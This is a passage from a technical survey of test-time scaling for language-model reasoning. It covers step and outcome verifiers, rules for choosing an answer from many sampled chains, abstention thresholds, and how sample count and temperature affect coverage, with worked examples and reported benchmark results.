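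p = Σₜ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ / α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ / α)

The constant α controls how close the sum is to the highest value. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and α = 0.2, the result is 0.87, whereas a plain average would be 0.37. Every step keeps some weight, so training affects all the step scores. The method beat earlier step scorers trained on final answers at finding errors and in best-of-n selection. But it assumes that every step was correct whenever the final answer is right, so chains that reach the right answer despite a wrong step still give it misleading training data.

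Zhang, Shan and colleagues use both kinds of label. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were correct. A chain's score is the product of 1 − h(t) over all its steps. Training raises this score for chains with right answers. For chains with wrong answers, it lowers the score and raises the probability of a first error at the labelled step. In the MATH-500 test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 128 chains, this method reached 56.6%, two points above the PRM. The model cannot represent a recovery, because it assumes that a chain that has gone wrong stays wrong.

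Reasoning state propagation, the method of Gan and colleagues, allows for recoveries. For each step, the model estimates a break probability αₜ, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability βₜ, that it fixes an earlier error. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

gₜ = gₜ₋₁ · (1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁) · βₜ, with g₀ = 1

Suppose a chain for the bike problem first gives 60 − 20 = 40 as the answer, and the model assigns this step a break probability of 0.9, so g₁ = 0.1. The next step accounts for the forgotten stop and corrects the result, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8. Then g₂ = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.82, whereas the minimum rule would have left the chain at 0.1.

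Step labels train the values of gₜ along the chain, and outcome labels train the final value, which is also the chain's score. The final value depends on every break and repair probability, so an outcome label also affects the estimates for earlier steps. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and three outcome-labelled chains for every step-labelled one.

Reasoning state propagation reached an average best-of-n accuracy of 74.4% on MATH-500 across six generators and pool sizes from 8 to 128 chains. A verifier trained only on outcome labels reached 73.9%, a process reward model (PRM) trained only on step labels reached 69.1%, and a single chain was correct 64.4% of the time. The outcome-only verifier's lead over the PRM conflicts with the 2023 result, but the outcome labels here were unusually clean because a language model had filtered out chains that reached a right answer through invalid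 reasoning.

In their ablation, the same model trained on outcome labels alone averaged 74.2% in best-of-n, only 0.2 points lower than with step labels. Its score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a chain, fell more, from 65.8% to 56.2%.

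## Rules for picking an answer from scored chains

Once a verifier has scored the chains, the system needs a rule for picking one answer. Best-of-n takes the answer from the highest-scoring chain, while majority voting ignores the scores and takes the most common answer. Other rules combine the scores with the agreement among chains. The best choice depends on how reliable the scores are and whether a program can tell when two answers are the same.

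### Four rules applied to six chains

Suppose a generator writes six chains for one problem. One chain ends in 18 and scores 0.91. Two end in 20 and score 0.70 and 0.66. Three end in 24 and score 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. If aᵢ is the final answer of chain i and sᵢ is its score, the four main rules are:

- Best-of-n returns the chain with the highest sᵢ.
- Majority voting returns the answer that the most chains reach.
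- Verifier-weighted voting adds up the scores behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total: â = argmax over a of Σᵢ sᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a).
- Top-k voting keeps the k chains with the highest scores and takes a majority vote among them.

| Rule | 18 | 20 | 24 | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n (highest score) | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 18 |
| Majority voting (votes) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
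| Weighted voting (total score) | 0.91 | 1.36 | 0.45 | 20 |
| Top-3 voting (votes) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

Top-k voting is equivalent to best-of-n when k = 1 and to majority voting when k = 6.

These scores cannot all be good estimates of the probability that a chain is correct. Only one answer can be right, but the scores for two different answers, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to more than 1. A verifier that scores each chain separately cannot detect this conflict, so the selection rule has to resolve it.

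Best-of-n gets the right answer if the verifier's highest scores are reliable. Their reliability matters most on hard problems, where a single chain may avoid a mistake that most others make. Majority voting gets the right answer if the generator is usually right, even if the scores mean little, for example because the verifier was trained on chains from a very different generator. Weighted voting is a compromise for cases where the scores and the agreement among chains are both somewhat informative.

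### What the best weights would be

Adding up raw scores is convenient but not optimal. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the best weights for a question with two possible answers and voters whose errors are independent. A voter that is right with probability p should get weight log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds. If p is below 0.5, the weight is negative, so the vote counts against the answer the voter chose.

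The same derivation works for K possible answers if they are equally likely in advance and errors fall evenly on the wrong ones. The weight becomes

w = log((K − 1) · p / (1 − p))

Treating each score in the example as p gives these totals:

| Possible answers (K) | 18 | 20 | 24 | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.9 | −3.2 | 18 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 24 |

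When a question has only three possible answers, chains often agree by accident, so one high-scoring chain outweighs three low-scoring chains that agree. With a thousand possible answers, as on AIME, accidental agreement is so rare that the three chains narrowly win. But real chains come from the same generator and often share a mistake, so the formula gives their agreement too much weight.

Weighted voting can fail even when the scores are perfect. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that in the worst case, weighted voting stays below the optimum by a fixed amount, however many chains the system samples. This can happen when scores allow partial credit. If three chains agree on a half-right answer and score 0.5 each, their total of 1.5 beats a single chain with a fully right answer, which scores 1. If perfect scores can only be 0 or 1, wrong answers total 0 and cannot outvote a right one.

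### Evidence for weighted voting

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that weighted voting lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scoring chain. The reduction was slightly larger for generators trained by reinforcement learning.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, compared the three rules on the same chains. They sampled 100 chains per question, 20 from each of five prompts, and trained a small verifier on answer-match labels for 1,000 questions per task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CLUTRR, a test of inferring family relationships from short stories. The generators are GPT-3-era OpenAI models.

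| Task and generator | Majority voting | Best-of-n | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| GSM8K, text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| GSM8K, code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |
| CLUTRR, davinci | 45.9 | 93.2 | 92.5 |
| CLUTRR, code-davinci-002 | 43.8 | 95.9 | 95.9 |

With code-davinci-002 on GSM8K, best-of-n did 14 points worse than majority voting, but weighted voting with the same verifier scores beat both. The scores were informative, but the highest-scoring chain was often wrong. On CLUTRR, the verifier was so much better than majority voting that combining the two didn't help.

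Sareen and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 with the combined generator and verifier described earlier. On AIME 2024, weighted voting beat both majority voting and best-of-n whenever they sampled eight or more chains. This held for a generator that writes short chains and for one that writes long chains, and also when they prompted the generator to judge its own chains without training it as a verifier. The exam has only 30 problems, so the consistency across models is more convincing than the size of any one gap.

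Yang and colleagues adjust the balance between scores and votes by adding a constant β to every score before summing, so even a chain that scores zero counts as a partial vote. With their value of β = 0.15, the totals in the six-chain example are 1.06, 1.66 and 0.90, and the rule still returns 20. Once β exceeds 0.91, 24 wins because it has three votes.

How much a verifier can improve on a majority vote also depends on the task. *Selecting or Solving?*, a 2026 study of questions about videos, found that the improvement depended first on how close the vote already was to its ceiling. The verifier's strength mattered only when there was room for improvement.

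### How many chains should vote

In the 2021 GSM8K study, Cobbe and colleagues got the best results by taking a vote among the 3 to 5 highest-scoring chains out of 100. With 3,200 chains, the best number was about 30. A larger pool contains more high-scoring chains, so the vote can include more, but in both cases it excluded at least 95% of the chains.

Some newer systems filter the chains and then weight the votes. *Chronos* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network as the verifier. The network's input is a measure of the generator's confidence at each of the last 2,048 tokens, not the text, and it learns from answer-match labels. The system keeps the top 10% of 128 chains and takes a weighted vote among them. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it scored 74.4% on problems from a 2025 Harvard-MIT contest, compared with 60.6% for majority voting. On AIME 2025, the two methods tied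 at 86.7%. Each test had 30 problems, so the gain on the Harvard-MIT contest amounts to about four problems.

Strict filtering is risky when the scores are less reliable. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) ranks chains by the generator's own confidence, without a trained verifier. Keeping the top 10% of chains beat majority voting by 1.22 points on average over 20 settings. But it lowered accuracy in eight of them, by up to 4.69 points, because the most confident chains sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% was much safer, changing accuracy by between −0.21 and +0.73 points.

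No single cutoff for the share of chains to keep works on every benchmark. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tested every cutoff in steps of one percentage point, using 256 chains per question from Qwen3-8B. The best share to keep was 6% on one benchmark, 96% on another, and between those values on the other three. To choose a cutoff in advance, a developer therefore needs labelled problems similar to the ones the system will face.

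Filtering also helps only when the chains disagree to some extent. In *Adapter Thickets* (2026), filtering by the generator's own probabilities before a vote added about half a point for three pools of chains, but nothing for a fourth, whose errors were the most strongly correlated. When nearly all the chains make the same mistake, removing some of them rarely changes the winning answer.

### Declining to answer

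A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold τ. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits the theory to a 1970 paper by Chow, which gives an optimal rule for when to decline. Under the scoring described earlier, a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong answer costs c times as much, the system should answer only if its probability q of being right satisfies

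q > c / (1 + c)

For c = 4, the threshold is 0.8. In the six-chain example, best-of-n would return 18, which scored 0.91. Weighted voting chooses 20, and the chains that reached 20 have an average score of 0.68. If weighted voting used that average, it would return no answer.

Uesato and colleagues chose what share of problems to decline, then declined those whose selected chains scored lowest. Because they did not set a fixed score threshold, they did not need calibrated probabilities. With their supervised generator and a PRM, the error rate on answered problems fell from 14.1% to 2.7% when the system declined 30% of problems, and to 1.5% when it declined half. With an ORM, declining 30% also reduced the error rate about fivefold.

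Out of 1,000 problems, the system would get 141 wrong if it had to answer them all. Declining 300 removes about 122 of those errors but also about 178 right answers. Declining another 200 removes only about 11 more errors, along with about 189 right answers.

For this purpose, the scores must separate problems the system can solve from problems it can't, so pooled AUROC is a better measure here than for best-of-n.

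Yang and colleagues had their systems decline to answer when the average score behind the chosen answer was below 0.20. They used the scoring with c = 1 and report the average multiplied by 100. Their smaller system, which was 58.2% accurate, would earn 16.4 if it always answered, but earned 32.7 when it could decline. The larger system improved less, from 26.0 to 31.3.

### Proofs, essays and code

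Majority, weighted and top-k voting all need answers that a program can match, so they fail for proofs and essays. If all the answers are different, each gets one vote and majority voting becomes a random choice. Weighted voting becomes best-of-n, because each answer's total is a single chain's score. Best-of-n still works because it compares only the scores.

Programs sampled for the same problem usually differ as text, but a system can compare what they do. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a method that runs every candidate program on the same test inputs and votes according to how well their outputs agree. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, but the inputs must make right and wrong programs behave differently, so the method uses a model trained to write such inputs. It suits contest problems better than open-ended software because each input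 in a contest problem usually has one correct output.

Systems have to rely on scores to choose among proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad mathematics that uses three language models to grade each finalist proof from 0 to 7 without a reference solution. The system submits the proof with the highest average over 48 grades and breaks ties in favor of the shorter one. Averaging reduces random errors in the grades but not errors that the judges share.

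Shared or repeated mistakes are a danger when picking an answer. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, asked GPT-5 to judge 48 attempts at two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. A majority vote over five judgments did not fix the problem.

### Comparing chains with one another

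A model can read several chains at once and pick the best, instead of scoring each one separately. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) puts summaries of the chains into one prompt, with instructions to group the solutions by final answer, look for contradictions, eliminate solutions with clear errors and compare the rest. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with the number of the solution it judges best. The model needs no special training.

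A model's context length limits how many chains fit into one prompt, so larger pools go through a knockout tournament. With 64 chains, the system picks a winner from each of four groups of 16 and then compares the four winners. This takes five comparisons in two rounds, while a knockout between pairs would take 63 comparisons in six rounds. Accuracy was nearly the same for groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the main benefit of large groups is that they save time.

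Toshniwal and colleagues tested GenSelect on 256 problems from AIME and the Harvard-MIT contests of 2024 and 2025. The reasoning model QwQ-32B generated 64 chains per problem and also served as the judge.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM | 66.8 |
| Majority voting | 68.4 |
| QwQ-32B scoring each chain separately | 69.1 |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1 |
| GenSelect, majority vote over eight runs | 73.4 |
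| Coverage | 85.2 |

The same model did three points, or about eight problems, better when it compared chains than when it scored them separately. The best result closes 30% of the gap between majority voting and coverage. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the ORM's poor result to a mismatch between its training data and these chains.

A gain over majority voting doesn't show whether a model that reads candidate solutions is only selecting among them or also solving the problem itself (*Selecting or Solving?*). An equal-budget test helps address this concern. With QwQ-32B, a vote among 32 chains scored 68.0%, while 16 chains plus 16 GenSelect runs scored 71.9%, so the GenSelect runs helped more than the same number of extra chains. With the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528, GenSelect was slightly behind with four chains (82.4% against 82.8%) but ahead with 16 (87.1% against 84.4%).

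For proofs, the evidence is mixed on whether comparing candidates works better than scoring each one separately. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a strong scorer, ProofGrader, beat both knockout tournaments and comparisons of all pairs at every pool size. Mahdavi and colleagues found that the better method, separate scoring or comparing all pairs, depended on the model and the test set, and one set had only 29 problems.

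Pairwise comparison can be combined with repeated judging. A knockout tournament first narrows 256 proofs to 16, and a judge then scores each remaining proof 32 times. If each comparison eliminates one proof, this takes 240 comparisons and 512 judgments. Judging all 256 proofs 32 times would take 8,192 judgments, and comparing all pairs would take 32,640 comparisons. On one hard problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the combined method selected a correct proof half the time, while a simpler GenSelect baseline never did.

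### Checking only part of an answer

Sometimes a system can check individual claims in an answer even when there is no reliable judge for the whole answer. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed a selection rule for this situation in *Best-of-Evidence* and tested it on questions about medical images. The system lists the claims that the candidate answers make, such as which organ an image shows, and records whether each candidate asserts, denies or doesn't address each claim. Checking one claim can then raise some candidates' scores and lower others'.

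Each candidate starts with a score based on how many candidates share its answer, so with no checks the rule is majority voting. A check changes the scores by

log-odds(new score) = log-odds(old score) ± log(κ / (1 − κ))

The sign is positive for candidates that the result supports and negative for those it contradicts. κ measures how well this kind of check separates right candidates from wrong ones, and a value of 0.5 means the check provides no information. Suppose two candidates have scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and a check with κ = 0.7 contradicts the first and supports the second. Their scores become 0.30 and 0.61, so the second candidate is now chosen. If both candidates had made the same claim, the check would have moved their scores in the same direction and left their order unchanged.

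The system has a limited budget for checks. Looking up a structured fact uses 1 unit, asking a model to check one claim against the image uses 4, and asking it to judge a whole answer uses 8. At each step, the system estimates how much each possible check would raise the top score and runs the one with the largest expected gain per unit.

In theory, checking the claims that candidates share can take far fewer checks than checking whole candidates. If 64 candidates represent every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six perfect checks identify the right one. Checking whole candidates one at a time takes 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

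The practical gains were much smaller. The team generated 16 candidates per question with one vision-language model, used a larger one to make the checks and set a budget of 16 units.

| Question set | Gain over majority voting (points) | 95% interval | κ, one claim checked against the image | κ, whole answer judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 0.26 | −0.47 to 0.99 | 0.539 | 0.715 |
| PathVQA | 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.81 | 0.518 | 0.608 |
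| PMC-VQA | 0.58 | 0.19 to 0.97 | 0.502 | 0.623 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 0.40 | −0.15 to 0.95 | 0.514 | 0.642 |

Only two of the four gains are clearly above zero, and even these may be overestimated because the team estimated κ on the same questions it used for testing. The image checks of single claims were barely better than chance. Judgments of whole answers were more informative, although the method is meant for tasks where such judgments are unreliable.

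On VQA-Med, carefully choosing which claims to check beat choosing them at random by 1.11 points, but there was no clear difference on the other three datasets. The candidate pools also limited the gains. On MedXpertQA-MM, only 627 of the 1,333 questions that majority voting got wrong had a correct answer among the 16 candidates.

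## How many chains to sample, and at what temperature

The quality of the pool limits how well a selection rule can perform. Developers control the pool mainly through the number of chains n and the temperature T. These settings interact, so a temperature that works well for a single chain may produce a poor pool when a hundred are sampled.

### Near-copies and broken chains

At a temperature near zero, the generator picks its most likely token almost every time, so its chains for a problem are nearly identical. Tang, Chen and Cavallaro (2025), in *CarBoN*, compare this to buying 100 lottery tickets with the same number. If the most likely chain is right, one sample is enough, and if it is wrong, most of the others are wrong too. A low temperature therefore pushes the single-sample accuracy p for each problem toward 0 or 1, and extra chains help only when p is between those extremes.

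A high temperature gives more variety but also more broken chains. One bad token can ruin everything after it, so a high temperature does more harm to longer chains. If each token in a 300-token chain has a 0.01% chance of derailing it, 97% of chains survive. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 0.5%, only 22% survive. Tang and colleagues cite a report that a model sampled at T = 1.0 sometimes switched to Chinese characters in the middle of a solution.

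Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how accuracy on individual problems changes with temperature. They tested four models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench (programming) and Hi-ToM (multiple-choice questions about what characters believe about one another's beliefs). For each problem, they typically drew 1,500 chains at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2.

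Nearly every problem had a single best temperature, with accuracy falling on either side of it. As the temperature rose from zero, accuracy fell from 1 if the greedy chain was right, and rose from 0 to a peak before falling if it was wrong. On many easy problems, accuracy peaked just above temperature zero, so the generator needed only a little randomness to avoid a wrong greedy chain.

Training can also reduce variety. An overtrained generator, such as the one whose coverage fell in the 2021 GSM8K study, writes chains like those a less confident generator writes at a lower temperature. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) found that the best temperature varies by model, and that models whose training data closely match the task tend to need higher temperatures. The loss of variety from training may explain this result.

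### Why coverage grows slowly

The number of chains a problem needs depends heavily on p, the probability that a single sampled chain is correct. A 95% chance of at least one correct chain takes 9 chains at p = 0.3, 299 at p = 0.01 and 2,995 at p = 0.001. Most benchmarks contain problems of all these kinds, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how many chains are enough.

Iyengar gives an example using the MATH chains that Brown and colleagues released. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If that rate held for every problem, ten chains would give 96% coverage. The measured accuracies for the individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Even if ten chains always covered the other 84, overall coverage would be about 66%.

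The model can produce a correct chain for most of the 44 problems, since coverage of the 128 problems reached 98.44% with 10,000 chains per problem. But a pool of ordinary size usually contains no correct chain for these problems.

Iyengar also shows how slowly coverage can approach its limit. If all problems are equally hard, the uncovered share shrinks exponentially, as (1 − p)ⁿ. If a benchmark has many problems with p near zero, the uncovered share shrinks only as a power of n:

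uncovered share ≈ constant · n^(−α)

The exponent α is smaller when more of the problems have p near zero. At α = 0.5, halving the uncovered share takes four times as many chains. If a benchmark's accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is 1 and the average accuracy is 0.5. Ten chains then leave 1/11 of the problems uncovered, or 9%. If every problem had p = 0.5, ten chains would leave 0.1% uncovered.

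Adding chains from a second model may not help much, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the problem-by-problem accuracies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B.

### The best temperature for one chain and for a hundred

For any single problem, the best temperature does not depend on n, the number of chains sampled. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains that for every n, coverage (the chance that at least one chain is correct) rises with p, the chance that a single chain is correct. The temperature that maximizes p is therefore best for any n. But a system usually has to choose a temperature without knowing the best one for each problem, and the best compromise across problems does depend on n.

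Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, with these invented accuracies.

| Temperature | p, easy problems | p, hard problems | Coverage with 1 chain | Coverage with 100 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 0.001 | 45% | 55% |
| High | 0.6 | 0.02 | 31% | 93% |

With one chain, the low temperature gives better results because it is more accurate on the easy problems. With 100 chains, both temperatures cover the easy problems, so the difference between them comes from the hard ones. The high temperature raises p for these from 0.001 to 0.02, which makes at least one correct chain among the 100 much more likely. This would explain why Cobbe and colleagues got their best results at T = 0 with one guess and at T = 0.7 with 100.

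Orly and colleagues work out which problems matter most for a given n. They define the hardness H of a problem as the number of chains that gives 63% coverage (1 − 1/e, to be exact):

H = −1 / ln(1 − p)

If a single chain is correct with probability p, and H = 1/p, an extra chain adds the most coverage on problems with H = n. On other problems, the gain is αe^(1−α) times that maximum, where α = n/H. It stays above about 37% of the maximum for α between 0.16 and 3.15. With 100 chains, this range covers problems with p between roughly 0.2% and 3%. The system will almost certainly solve much easier problems and miss much harder ones, so temperature hardly affects the outcome on either.

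A developer can choose a temperature based on n without knowing exactly how hard the problems will be. Orly and colleagues tested this by giving random weights to problems of different hardness, choosing temperatures for the reweighted set, and measuring performance on the original set. Even when the weights distorted the mix of problems by a very large amount, about 90% of the reweightings reduced performance by less than 10%.

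### Pooling chains from several temperatures

If the best temperature differs between problems, a system could divide its chains among several temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested this with four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each problem, they sampled 1,024 chains at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, plus one greedy chain at temperature 0.

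They compared the coverage of this whole pool with that of the 1,024 chains at T = 0.6, the default setting. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Generator | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Hi-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.7 | 16.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 18.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.0 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
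| Qwen3-8B | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

The average gain is 7.3 points. Average accuracy per chain and coverage with few chains were nearly the same at every temperature. Differences appeared only in large pools, where rare successes on hard problems count.

There were 12,289 pooled chains per problem, compared with 1,024. More chains can raise coverage even if temperature makes no difference. For example, if a generator solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts at every temperature, 1,024 chains have a 19% chance of including a correct one, and 12,289 have a 91% chance.

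Wu and colleagues did run one test with a similar number of chains at a single temperature, drawing 13,312 chains per problem from Qwen3-4B at T = 0.7 on AIME 2025. Some problems that 1,024 chains had missed now had right answers, but a check of the reasoning with GPT-5 showed that these answers were guesses, so the extra chains had not solved any new problems. In this comparison, pooling temperatures improved coverage by 6.67 points, which is two of the 30 problems and half the gain in the table. The test covers only one model and one benchmark.

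The evidence that particular problems need particular temperatures is also weaker than it looks. For example, Qwen3-4B solved an AIME problem about counting the zeros of sin(7π sin 5x) between 0 and 2π in 2 of 1,024 chains at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a run of 1,024 chains would contain no successes about 14% of the time. Across many hard problems and 12 temperatures, chance alone would produce many such cases.

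Guessing may inflate some of the other gains. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 check the reasoning on AIME problems that a model solved less than 3% of the time, but they did not report such checks for the other benchmarks. Hi-ToM is multiple-choice, and they note that weaker models sometimes get its questions right for spurious reasons. Without Hi-ToM, the average gain is 6.6 points.

Pooling chains across temperatures takes less computation when temperatures 0.1 through 0.3 are left out and sampling stops early on easy problems. Sampling stops once at least 80% of the chains at each temperature agree on an answer and that answer is the same at every temperature. For Qwen3-8B, these two changes cut computation by 46% and lowered average coverage from 76.0% to 75.8%. Coverage fell much more for Qwen3-1.7B on Hi-ToM, from 55% to 42%.

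### One temperature chosen for the pool size

Orly and colleagues compared sampling at several temperatures with sampling at one, using the same total number of chains. They calculated the best possible division of n chains among temperatures, and for some values of n it beat any given fixed temperature by about 10%. But most of this advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature separately for each n. Dividing the chains evenly among temperatures, as Wu and colleagues did, was slightly worse than using the single temperature chosen for each n.

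Dividing the chains has a cost, because each problem then gets fewer chains at the temperature that suits it. Suppose two problems have different best temperatures, each with success rate P_best, and a temperature in between gives both problems the rate P_mid. If almost no chain succeeds at the other problem's best temperature, dividing the chains is better only when

P_best > 2 · P_mid

With n = 100 and P_best = 0.04, dividing the chains gives each problem 50 useful attempts and 87% coverage. Using the middle temperature for all 100 chains gives 95% coverage if P_mid = 0.03, but only 63% if P_mid = 0.01, in which case dividing is better.

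In the measurements, most problems of similar difficulty shared a temperature at which each reached at least half of its best success rate. This overlap shrank only slowly as problems got harder. Spreading chains over many temperatures is therefore mainly useful when a developer has no labelled problems for tuning a single temperature.

### Temperature when a learned verifier chooses

Both of these studies measured coverage, so they used the true answers to decide whether a pool had succeeded. A learned verifier would have to find the correct chain without those answers. On the problems that are covered only after pooling, there may be only two or three correct chains among thousands. Wu and colleagues looked at one hard problem with 2 correct chains out of 1,024 and found that the generator was not clearly more confident in the correct ones. Conditional selection accuracy is likely to be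 low on such problems, so a 7.3-point gain in coverage could produce a much smaller gain in returned accuracy.

Tang and colleagues tested sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6 with a learned verifier, a 7-billion-parameter PRM whose final step score served as the chain's score. They sampled up to 64 chains per MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and selected answers by majority voting, best-of-n and verifier-weighted voting.

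Lower temperatures generally gave higher accuracy under all three rules, but at very low temperatures extra chains added little, especially for majority and weighted voting. At higher temperatures, accuracy started lower and gained more as n grew, though it dropped sharply at T = 1.6. The best temperature overall was 0.8. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that lower temperatures generally worked better when a learned verifier selected among chains from Gemma 2B at T = 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5.

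CarBoN, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, adjusts the generator separately for each problem:

1. Sample half the chains at T = 0.8 and score them with the verifier.
2. Take the top-scoring quarter of these chains. Find the temperature, and a shift in the generator's logits, that make them most probable.
3. Sample the other half with these settings, then select an answer from all n chains.

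The fitted temperature was higher for harder problems and for larger n. This agrees with the coverage studies, but a temperature that makes high-scoring chains probable does not necessarily give the best accuracy. Tang and colleagues also tested the temperature and the shift separately. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with weighted voting.

| Adjustment | Llama-3.2-1B, 64 chains | Llama-3.2-1B, 256 chains | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 chains | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 256 chains |
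|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (T = 0.8) | 48.6 | 50.8 | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| Temperature only | 49.6 | 50.6 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| Shift only | 49.0 | 51.2 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Both | 51.0 | 51.8 | 77.2 | 77.8 |

With both adjustments, 64 chains did slightly better than 256 chains without them. Changing only the temperature helped with 64 chains but not with 256. All these differences are small, and a one-point difference is five problems.

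The temperature-only row is also the closest available test of using a learned verifier to rank a mixed-temperature pool, since half the chains come from T = 0.8 and half from the fitted temperature. It shows no consistent benefit. The test is limited to two temperatures per problem, which may be close together. There is little evidence on wider mixtures, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Orly and colleagues used a learned verifier to select from them.

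### Verifiers and unfamiliar temperatures

Developers often train a verifier on chains sampled at a single temperature. Cobbe and colleagues used 0.7, and Lightman and colleagues used 1.0 for their ORM. If the temperature changes later, the verifier has to score chains with a different mix of mistakes than the chains it was trained on.

In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) tested how a verifier is affected when the sampling temperature changes between training and testing. Their verifier is a set of decision trees that takes the generator's hidden states as input and learns from labels recording whether each chain's final answer matches the reference answer. They trained versions of it on GSM8K chains that Llama 3.1 8B generated at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1, then tested each version at all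 five.

AUROC increased with the temperature of both the training chains and the test chains. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that training chains sampled at higher temperatures are more varied and include more problems with both right and wrong answers. They suspect that high temperatures in the test chains produce mistakes that are easier to detect. They trained their final verifier on a mixture of chains sampled at five temperatures from 0 to 1.0.

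A higher AUROC on chains sampled at high temperature does not mean that the system will choose better answers. Suppose two correct chains score 0.8 and 0.7, and two wrong ones score 0.9 and 0.3. The AUROC is 0.50, and best-of-n returns a wrong chain. Adding four garbled chains that each score 0.05 raises the AUROC to 0.83, but best-of-n still returns the same wrong chain. The result supports training on varied chains, but it does not show which temperature to use when answering questions.

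### Steering generation instead of reranking

A selection rule can only return a chain that the generator sampled. If correct chains are very rare, a system can instead use a verifier during generation to favor promising steps.

Selecting among candidates at each step can give higher coverage than sampling whole chains, even when both methods sample each difficult step 25 times. Suppose a problem has three difficult steps, and the generator gets each one right 10% of the time. A whole chain is correct with probability 0.001, so 25 chains give 2.5% coverage. If the system instead writes five chains, sampling five candidates for each difficult step, and a perfect step verifier picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, each step succeeds with probability 0.41 and each chain with probability 0.07. The five chains together give 30% coverage.

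Real step verifiers make mistakes, and steering can compound them. Beam search, a common form of steering, keeps the partial chains with the highest scores and drops the rest. If a wrong partial chain scores too high, its continuations can become most or all of the chains the search keeps.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use random acceptance to reduce this risk. Their method, VGSC, samples a candidate for the next step and accepts it with probability

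w = (V · Q)^α

Here V is a PRM's estimate that the step is correct, and Q is a second model's estimate that a continuation from this point will reach the right answer. The exponent α controls how strongly these scores affect the choice. A step with V = 0.95 and Q = 0.9 is accepted with probability 0.86 at α = 1 and 0.46 at α = 5. For a step with V = 0.9 and Q = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.02. If VGSC rejects five candidates in a row, it picks one of them with probability proportional to w/(1 − w). It generates five chains this way and takes a majority vote.

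Q is needed because a correct step can get a high V without moving the chain toward an answer, as when it only restates the problem.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. All the methods in the table used T = 1.0. The token and compute figures are averages per MATH problem, with compute in trillions of operations.

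| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens generated | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 47.9 | 587 | 2.1 |
| Majority voting, 25 chains | 56.2 | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Weighted voting, 25 chains | 59.4 | 14,791 | 253.1 |
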